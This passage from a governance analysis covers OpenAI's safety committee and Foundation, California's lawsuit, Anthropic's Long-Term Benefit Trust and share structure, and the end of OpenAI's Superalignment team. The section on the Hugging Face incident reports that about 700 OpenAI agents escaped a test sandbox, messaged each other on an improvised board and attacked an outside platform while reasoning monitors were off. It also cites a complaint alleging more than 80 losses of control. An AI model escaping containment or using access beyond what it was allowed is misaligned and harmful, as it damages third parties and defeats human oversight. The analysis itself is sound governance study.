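Kolter gave the best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

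Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a report on OpenAI's first year under the conditions, and finds it encouraging. The lawyers and advocates from two nonprofits who wrote the report are critics of the restructuring, so they had no motive to flatter the committee. But they point out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee asked for delays. The committee existed before October 2025, so one or both formal requests may predate the restructuring.

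The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that hardly affect them. They can easily grant a week to finish a test, unless a competitor is about to release a similar model. The informal delays may be better evidence of routine influence, because a company that expects awkward questions has reason to do more testing before the committee meets. None of this shows what would happen if the committee refused to approve a product that OpenAI badly needed.

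### The overlapping boards

When the company completed its restructuring, its board and the Foundation's had the same members except for Kolter. The same people therefore owe a duty to the mission when they meet as the Foundation's board, but as the company's board they must also consider shareholders on most questions. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in these duties, provided by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

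The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's main sanction. If the company's board defied the SSC, the Foundation could dismiss the directors responsible, but those same directors would make up most of the voters. Not For Private Gain adds that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The chairman, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run financial companies that buy from OpenAI. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

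Directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company should be better informed than the 2023 board was, because they see the company's documents and know its executives. But this helps the public only if they are willing to act on what they learn.

The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that Foundation staff help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to work on grants, and still had no chief executive in September. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that he sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, though the question was about research, not oversight. The committee may have help that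 OpenAI has not announced. If it has none, the Foundation's board shares the blame with the company, because the support agreement lets the board insist on the staff it needs.

OpenAI has also not published the contract that contains the approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders do not know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

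The Foundation's finances may also make it less cautious. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the SSC a reason to favour speed. The directors could persuade themselves that enriching the charity would do more good than delaying a model, even though they would not receive the money themselves.

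### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, while Not For Private Gain used OpenAI's disclosures and press reports to work out what the company knew beforehand:

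- **12 May:** Agents began to exchange messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed them that month but did not understand the significance.
- **27 June:** Staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
- **Mid-July:** The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.
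- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Only afterwards, about a week after the attack, did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced what had happened. It also named two new directors that day, both of whom joined both boards.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. The company had warnings for two months, and each decision to continue concerned safety and security, the one area in which it may consider only the mission.

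Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. If it did, it failed to stop the evaluations. If it did not, the right of its chair, Kolter, to see the board's papers was too weak, because it covers only what reaches the directors. An engineer who treats a crashed server as a routine fault will not report it to the board, so Kolter will not hear about it.

The incident also exposed a gap in the committee's best-known power, halting releases, because these models did their damage during testing. The SSC also oversees development and can demand safety measures short of blocking a release, which might include stopping a test. Outsiders don't have the text of the approval right, so they cannot tell whether the company would have needed the committee's permission to resume the evaluations on 7 July.

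OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. That is part of the committee's job, but its own oversight had not prevented the failure being investigated. The company promised better isolation for its tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In August it paused some work on Astra, its next major model, because it thought the model's hacking abilities might be critical. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a later essay, the company said that this had "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In November it admitted staff from four outside organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

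The September pause was the kind of costly decision a safety committee is meant to bring about, but it is unclear whether the SSC had any part in it. By then the company also had to worry about regulators, customers and the chance of another attack, and managers might have stopped the work for those reasons alone.

Not For Private Gain is more critical of OpenAI's written rules. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, OpenAI said it would add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached that level. It had not made this update when it designated Astra as critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, although it had announced in August that one was coming. In May, OpenAI published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with state and European law. California can fine the company for breaking this policy,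 which mostly covers models in use outside the company. The fuller Preparedness Framework also applies to internal use, but OpenAI follows it largely by choice. The SSC's right to go beyond the thresholds therefore matters most for internal models, which the legally enforceable policy covers least.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's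 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If so, a year of regular meetings under the memorandum did not get the attorney general the information he wanted, even though OpenAI had promised him timely information about its operations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for something every major AI laboratory had encountered. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's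 incident the most serious.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so he did not need the 2025 conditions to bring these claims. Xinhua reports that the penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, they would owe $400,000, which is little for a company that investors have valued at more than $1 trillion. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation. Bonta's other requests could cost OpenAI more, because he wants the court to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

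Bonta has given the Foundation's directors a new reason to supervise the company by naming the Foundation as a defendant, because they can no longer assume that only the business will be held liable for its mistakes. But his complaint refers to the two organisations together as "OpenAI", while the memorandum describes the Foundation as an independent overseer.

California's government also benefits financially from AI companies. They attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Resource dependence theory would predict that the attorney general would be cautious. Bonta did choose to negotiate in 2025, but he went to court after a public attack and a dispute over information.

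Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A group of 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). This pressure makes another failure more damaging for OpenAI, but only California and Delaware negotiated the conditions on the Foundation's control.

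### The first anniversary and a stock market listing

The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find a Foundation director besides Kolter who would not sit on the company's board. OpenAI did so about six weeks early, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been made for public relations, since two of eleven directors is still a small minority.

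Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, said that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and called these estimates subjective. He wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. OpenAI may have wanted his reputation, as organisations do in Selznick's formal co-optation. But after such a statement, his resignation would publicly embarrass OpenAI, especially just before a share sale, which gives him some leverage as long as OpenAI believes he might leave.

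Not For Private Gain noted in September that no annual report had appeared, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December. The memorandum requires public reports "at least annually". The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so a first report more than a year later would be hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of those words, though OpenAI might argue that it still has time because the memorandum names no date. The report would also be the natural place to explain what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack.

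OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 and now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The Foundation's rights last as long as it keeps its Class N shares, so a listing would not by itself end them. The Foundation's board could decide to give up the shares, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

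Ordinary shareholders can already remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. Assuming that every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes all of its shares against a removal, investors would need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares if the Foundation still held its original 26 per cent. Not For Private Gain estimates that fundraising in March 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22 per cent, which would lower that figure to 86 per cent. If a listing and later share sales reduced the stake to 15 per cent, investors would need 78 per cent. They could use this power to make it riskier for a director to put the mission first, but not to seize control.

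They would also see the financial cost of caution more clearly, because a delayed release could lower the share price within hours, and with it the value of employees' shares. OpenAI has already struggled to raise private money, collecting less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest funding round, so it may be especially reluctant to disappoint new investors.

Companies that sell shares to the American public normally have to describe who controls them and file their important contracts, so a listing might finally reveal the wording of the SSC's approval right. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before any listing, according to the Economic Security Project, which has a director in the coalition. He could negotiate changes now, while OpenAI wants a clean prospectus. After the listing, OpenAI could object that thousands of new investors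 had bought shares under the existing terms.

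## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its founders and its investors

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They started Anthropic in 2021 with a different safeguard. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can overrule or abolish the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, shareholders could not vote the directors out, so employees and Microsoft forced them out.

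Anthropic also depends on much larger companies. Amazon and Google own big stakes in it, rent it computing power and sell its models to their own customers. The trust can keep Anthropic to its purpose only if Anthropic can refuse these companies' demands and still operate.

### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a *purpose trust*, which Delaware law allows, and it serves an aim instead of particular people. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

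A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so its founding agreement has to name someone else who can. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Under these terms, an investor could sue the trustees for being too strict, but a member of the public could not sue them for being too lenient.

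The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this requirement does not give the trust a right to block them. The trust has no general veto like the one OpenAI's Foundation holds over changes to OpenAI's mission, and it does not set strategy or approve models.

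An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it had all its board seats (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). That is correct, but the trust chooses most of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to do it or replace them with people who would, and the directors would still have to reach their own judgement.

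Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust.

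### From one seat to a majority

An early version of the trust appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. When Anthropic described the finished design in 2023, it called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to present as an example to others. The trust would at first choose one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money, giving it a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

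Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. A month later Jay Kreps, whom the trust had chosen in 2024, stepped down, which apparently left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The trust has a right to a majority of the *authorised* seats, so it can regain its majority after a resignation, but only once it fills the vacancy.

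The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on agreements with the directors makes sense, because after it passed the trustees would have been negotiating with a board they had largely chosen. Anthropic called the stockholders' power a "failsafe". The supermajority needed to use it would rise as the trust gained seats, on the theory that the company would by then have more experience and less need to correct mistakes.

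### The founders' share

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It completed the sale that month, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. The buyers' votes will rarely decide anything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of stock.

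| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share, 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
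| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share that new issues of stock cannot dilute. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they would keep the controlling vote even if they gave away 98 per cent. The trust's share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other three, so public investors cannot put anyone on the board against the founders' wishes.

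Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that any four of the seven can therefore direct it, and that Amodei cannot do so alone. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, as could happen if only six of them voted, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes.

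The arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The company takes back the share without payment 450 days later, about a year and a half after the number of founders first fell below three. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They could not replace them all at once, because the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported. A hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win most of those seats.

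The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep all its rights when the founders leave. It would also no longer face a bloc of seven founders with more than half the general vote. The trust's formal power will therefore be greatest after the founders have left, provided that they and the other stockholders have not weakened it first.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan, who runs a business that must show regulators its products are safe before it can sell them, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. A board can usually take back the powers it delegates to a committee, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has a contractual right to halt releases.

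Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

### Who can remove the trust

Reports before the filing put the supermajority needed to remove the trust at 85 per cent of the votes. If that rule applies to the general vote and the founders use their 50.1 per cent in favour of removal, they would need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about 70 per cent of the Class A vote.

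If the founders oppose removing the trust, it cannot be removed, because everyone else together has only 49.9 per cent of the vote. If the founders deadlock, their votes are cast to match the Class A vote, and 85 per cent of that vote would have to favour removal. The same 85 per cent threshold would apply once Class F had ended. The founders' share therefore protects the trust from investors but makes it easier for the founders to remove it.

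The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million for each founder, including some options, or 1.7 billion in total. If these shares made up a sixth of the Class A vote, and the founders also voted them for removal, they would need only about 64 per cent of the rest. But many small investors never vote. Under a rule that counts all votes, not just those cast, each absent shareholder would in effect support the trust.

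This calculation may not describe the current rule. The prospectus gives Class T its own conditions for amendment, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This suggests that changes to the trust are among the limited matters on which Class E votes. If so, the founders might need the support of employees more than that of outside investors, and employees would decide whether a dispute between the founders and the trustees ended in the trust's removal.

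Employees could judge better than a pension fund whether a model is dangerous, and many of them joined because of Anthropic's stated purpose. But they also work for the founders and own stock whose price might fall if the trust's directors stopped a release. At OpenAI, almost all of the people in a similar position signed the letter against the board.

### Amazon, Google and the cost of computing

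Anthropic accepted billions of dollars from Amazon and Google without giving them control. Legal filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 per cent. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Both companies now hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A. It generally turns into voting stock only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

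These limits are stronger than a promise not to interfere, because they leave the investor with no votes. But the founders can already outvote everyone else, so the limits make little difference for now. They will matter more when Class F ends, because a company with a tenth of the votes could then have one of the largest shares of the vote in elections for the other directors.

Google and Amazon have other means of pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than one year of revenue.

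Amazon's cloud business accounts for more than $100 billion of these promises, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon and Google also offer Claude to companies that already buy their cloud services, which gives them some control over how Anthropic reaches its customers. Google's Gemini competes with Claude. A shareholder without a vote could still deliver chips late, raise prices when a contract ends, or recommend its own model first.

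Under resource dependence theory, Amazon's and Google's power over Anthropic depends partly on how easily Anthropic could replace them. Anthropic now has several suppliers, including Elon Musk's xAI, from which it reportedly rents computers for $1.25 billion a month. That is safer than OpenAI's position in 2023, when it had no other supplier of similar size to Microsoft. Amazon and Google would also hurt themselves by damaging Anthropic, since each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. But few companies can supply computing on this scale, and several of them are now investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, joined Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies in buying another $26 billion of stock alongside the public sale.

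With the new money, Anthropic could hold back a model for several months and still pay its suppliers. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding about $79.4 billion from the public sale and the $26 billion from the chip and cloud companies gives roughly $237 billion, more than three times the commitments due in the next year. A halt lasting years would be harder to afford, because the larger commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. The trust can change the directors, but the company would still be bound by the same contracts.

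### Claude Mythos and the dropped pause commitment

There is little public evidence of the trust using its influence. The best example is the trustees' reported advice to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that it could also have helped attackers. Anthropic did limit the release in April 2026, offering a preview to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first.

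This would be a real success if the trustees had talked Anthropic out of a planned general release. But the company's managers had their own reasons for caution, including the harm to its reputation if criminals used the model, and the restricted release impressed customers and governments. The reported advice shows that trustees hear about important models before the public does. Under Anthropic's safety policy, they receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Like the OpenAI committee's requests for more information, these reports may lead staff to prepare more carefully even if no trustee ever objects.

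The trust's role in a decision with higher stakes is harder to see. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and committed Anthropic to pausing development if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause unilaterally if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it would publish a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on risk.

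The company argued that a developer that stops alone does not make the world safer if less careful competitors continue. This is a serious argument, and the founders had made a version of it from the start, saying they had to build leading models to study and influence them. But the pressure to cut corners is usually greatest when a race is close, so a promise that lapses whenever a competitor is near will lapse when it would be most useful.

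Anthropic consults the trust about changes to the policy, and the board approves them. In February the trust's directors would not be a majority for another two months, so they could not have blocked the change alone. The trustees may have agreed with it, or they may have objected privately and lost. The new version binds the company less but gives the trustees some further tasks, reportedly including the right to ask for outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

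The prospectus seems to reflect the same reasoning. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also found that the company expects to fall behind if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic did warn investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported, but it did not promise to do so in any particular case.

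On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Read literally, the pledge restores much of what the company gave up in February, since it contains no exception for a close competitor. But it is a chief executive's statement, and the board can keep a weaker written policy without breaking any rule. The trustees could ask their directors to write the pledge into the policy.

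### Can a removable guardian restrain anyone?

The best-known criticism of the trust's design is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It mainly objects that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published how large a majority they would need. If ordinary investors could do this with just over half the votes, the trust would restrain them only as long as they allowed it to.

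The numbers now known make this complaint much weaker for outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders on anything and, under the reported rule, could not remove the trust without the founders. Another concern in the post was that the company and its stockholders could enforce the trust agreement but the trustees could not. On this point, Morley and colleagues refer to the part of Delaware law that lets a purpose trust name who can enforce it. The enforcement clause probably concerns what happens if the trustees neglect the trust's purpose, and it need not stop the trust from defending its own right to elect directors.

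The criticism is stronger when applied to the founders. They run the company, so they are the people a safety body would most often need to restrain. They also have over half the general vote and a good chance of winning over their employees. The company chose the first trustees, must be consulted about new ones, and controls most of the information trustees receive. Nothing suggests that the current trustees are timid, but a timid trustee could easily avoid confronting the company.

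Critics also ask whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. The original five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. By October 2026 the trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
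- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

The trust's fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its defenders can reply that its main job is to choose and judge directors, which Bernanke and Shah have done or seen done at large institutions. The trustees can also hire experts. But trustees who cannot assess a technical report have to rely on someone who can, and the easiest people to ask work for Anthropic. Filling the empty seat with an independent safety researcher would answer much of this criticism with few drawbacks.

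The case for making the trust removable rests on what happened at other companies. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could do great damage to Unilever and that nobody could easily remove them. He called this "an ill-considered arrangement" and saw the same problem in OpenAI's old board. When there is no lawful way to overrule a guardian, people who badly want to will find another way, as Magnum did when it rewrote the rules on who could be a director and OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave together. A failsafe lets the losing side organise a vote instead, which might keep the company intact and let the guardian survive a dispute it wins.

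When investors and clients called Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, during OpenAI's crisis, he relied on the trust's design and told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim but that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

Hadfield seems right, because the failsafe is slow. A listed company has to send its shareholders documents and give them notice before they vote, which takes weeks, while OpenAI's board lost in five days. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei on a Friday, the share structure wouldn't stop employees from threatening to leave by Sunday, or Google, Amazon and Microsoft from offering them jobs. The trust would need to have won over many of those employees beforehand, but it has done little to make itself known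 outside the boardroom.

The failsafe may also make the trustees too cautious. If they know that the founders and staff can remove them, they have reason to press only for what those groups would tolerate. Some restraint is healthy, since the trustees could be wrong. But it means that the trust is most useful against outside investors, whom the founders can already outvote, and least useful when the founders and staff have persuaded themselves that a dangerous model is safe.

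Since the listing, shareholders have needed only $2 million of stock between them to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose. At the offer price, that was about 24,000 shares, which a charity or a group of worried citizens could buy. Such a suit would be hard to win, but it might force Anthropic to disclose what its directors and trustees knew when they approved a model.

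## Safety teams inside AI companies

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors can decide who sits on a company's board. Most people who work on AI safety have no such power, because they are ordinary employees. Their managers set their budgets and can move them to another department or close their team. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, is the best-documented example, because one of its leaders criticised the company publicly as he left and several people who knew its work talked to a reporter.

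### A promise of computing power

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the company's Superalignment team. Its task was to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no solution and gave itself four years to find one. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. Researchers would also use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and would deliberately train badly behaved models to check that their tests could detect such models.

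This work needs *compute*, meaning the processing power of specialised chips. OpenAI therefore pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many readers took this to mean a fifth of the company's computers. The Center for AI Safety, for example, told readers of its newsletter that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", and the South China Morning Post ran a similar headline.

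The actual commitment was smaller and much vaguer. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count other teams' work toward the pledge. It also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing one person familiar with the team, that nobody ever explained this to the researchers, who could think of at least three interpretations.

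A hypothetical example shows how much these differed. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and used 50 units in the first year after that, 150 in the second, 450 in the third and 1,350 in the fourth.

| Interpretation | Units in the first year | Share of compute used that year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 40 per cent | 80 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 10 per cent | 20 |
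| 1 per cent a year for three years, then the rest | 1 | 2 per cent | 20 |

Twenty units would be 1 per cent of the 2,000 that the company used over the four years. Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, alignment research might have received only a tiny share of the company's computers.

OpenAI pledged the compute to its Superalignment team in a blog post, and nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge. The board could have ordered management to provide the chips, but it would first have had to decide how many the company owed. The Ben & Jerry's contract had avoided this problem by setting the yearly donation with a formula, whereas the Superalignment researchers had to ask for their compute every quarter.

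### Refused requests and the break-up of the team

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the normal quarterly budget. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

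The low total does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because spreading the compute evenly over four years would have given the team only a little over 4 per cent of the July 2023 stock by the following May. The refusals are better evidence of a broken promise, since a company that meant to catch up later would still have had reason to approve some of the requests. But chips were scarce, and Kahn's sources did not say how often OpenAI turned down other teams. If it refused nearly everyone, the researchers had the same problem as their colleagues, though only the researchers had been publicly promised compute.

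Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman and then lost his board seat. Sutskever never returned to work, and the five sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, the team could not get its chips even when Sutskever, one of its leaders, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director.

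OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

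OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and emphasised models already in development much more than theories about controlling future ones. They did not explain what had happened to the promised compute, but their reply suggests that the dispute was about research as well as compute. If nobody can learn much about a superintelligent system before building something close to it, a large theoretical programme may be a poor use of scarce compute.

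### OpenAI's later teams

OpenAI closed two more teams with broad aims. The AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other groups. The Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission, had about six members. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

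OpenAI's Preparedness team has been more durable. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, but kept the team and advertised for a new head at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably kept the team because its release policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires the tests. The company could launch a product without hearing from AGI Readiness, but it would have had to break or rewrite its policy to launch one without the tests.

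A safety team can keep existing while its members leave. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that many other safety staff have left. After such departures, newcomers have to rebuild working relationships with the engineers whose models they check. The departures alone do not show that OpenAI treated its safety staff badly, because competitors recruit them eagerly.

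### Google moves its responsibility team

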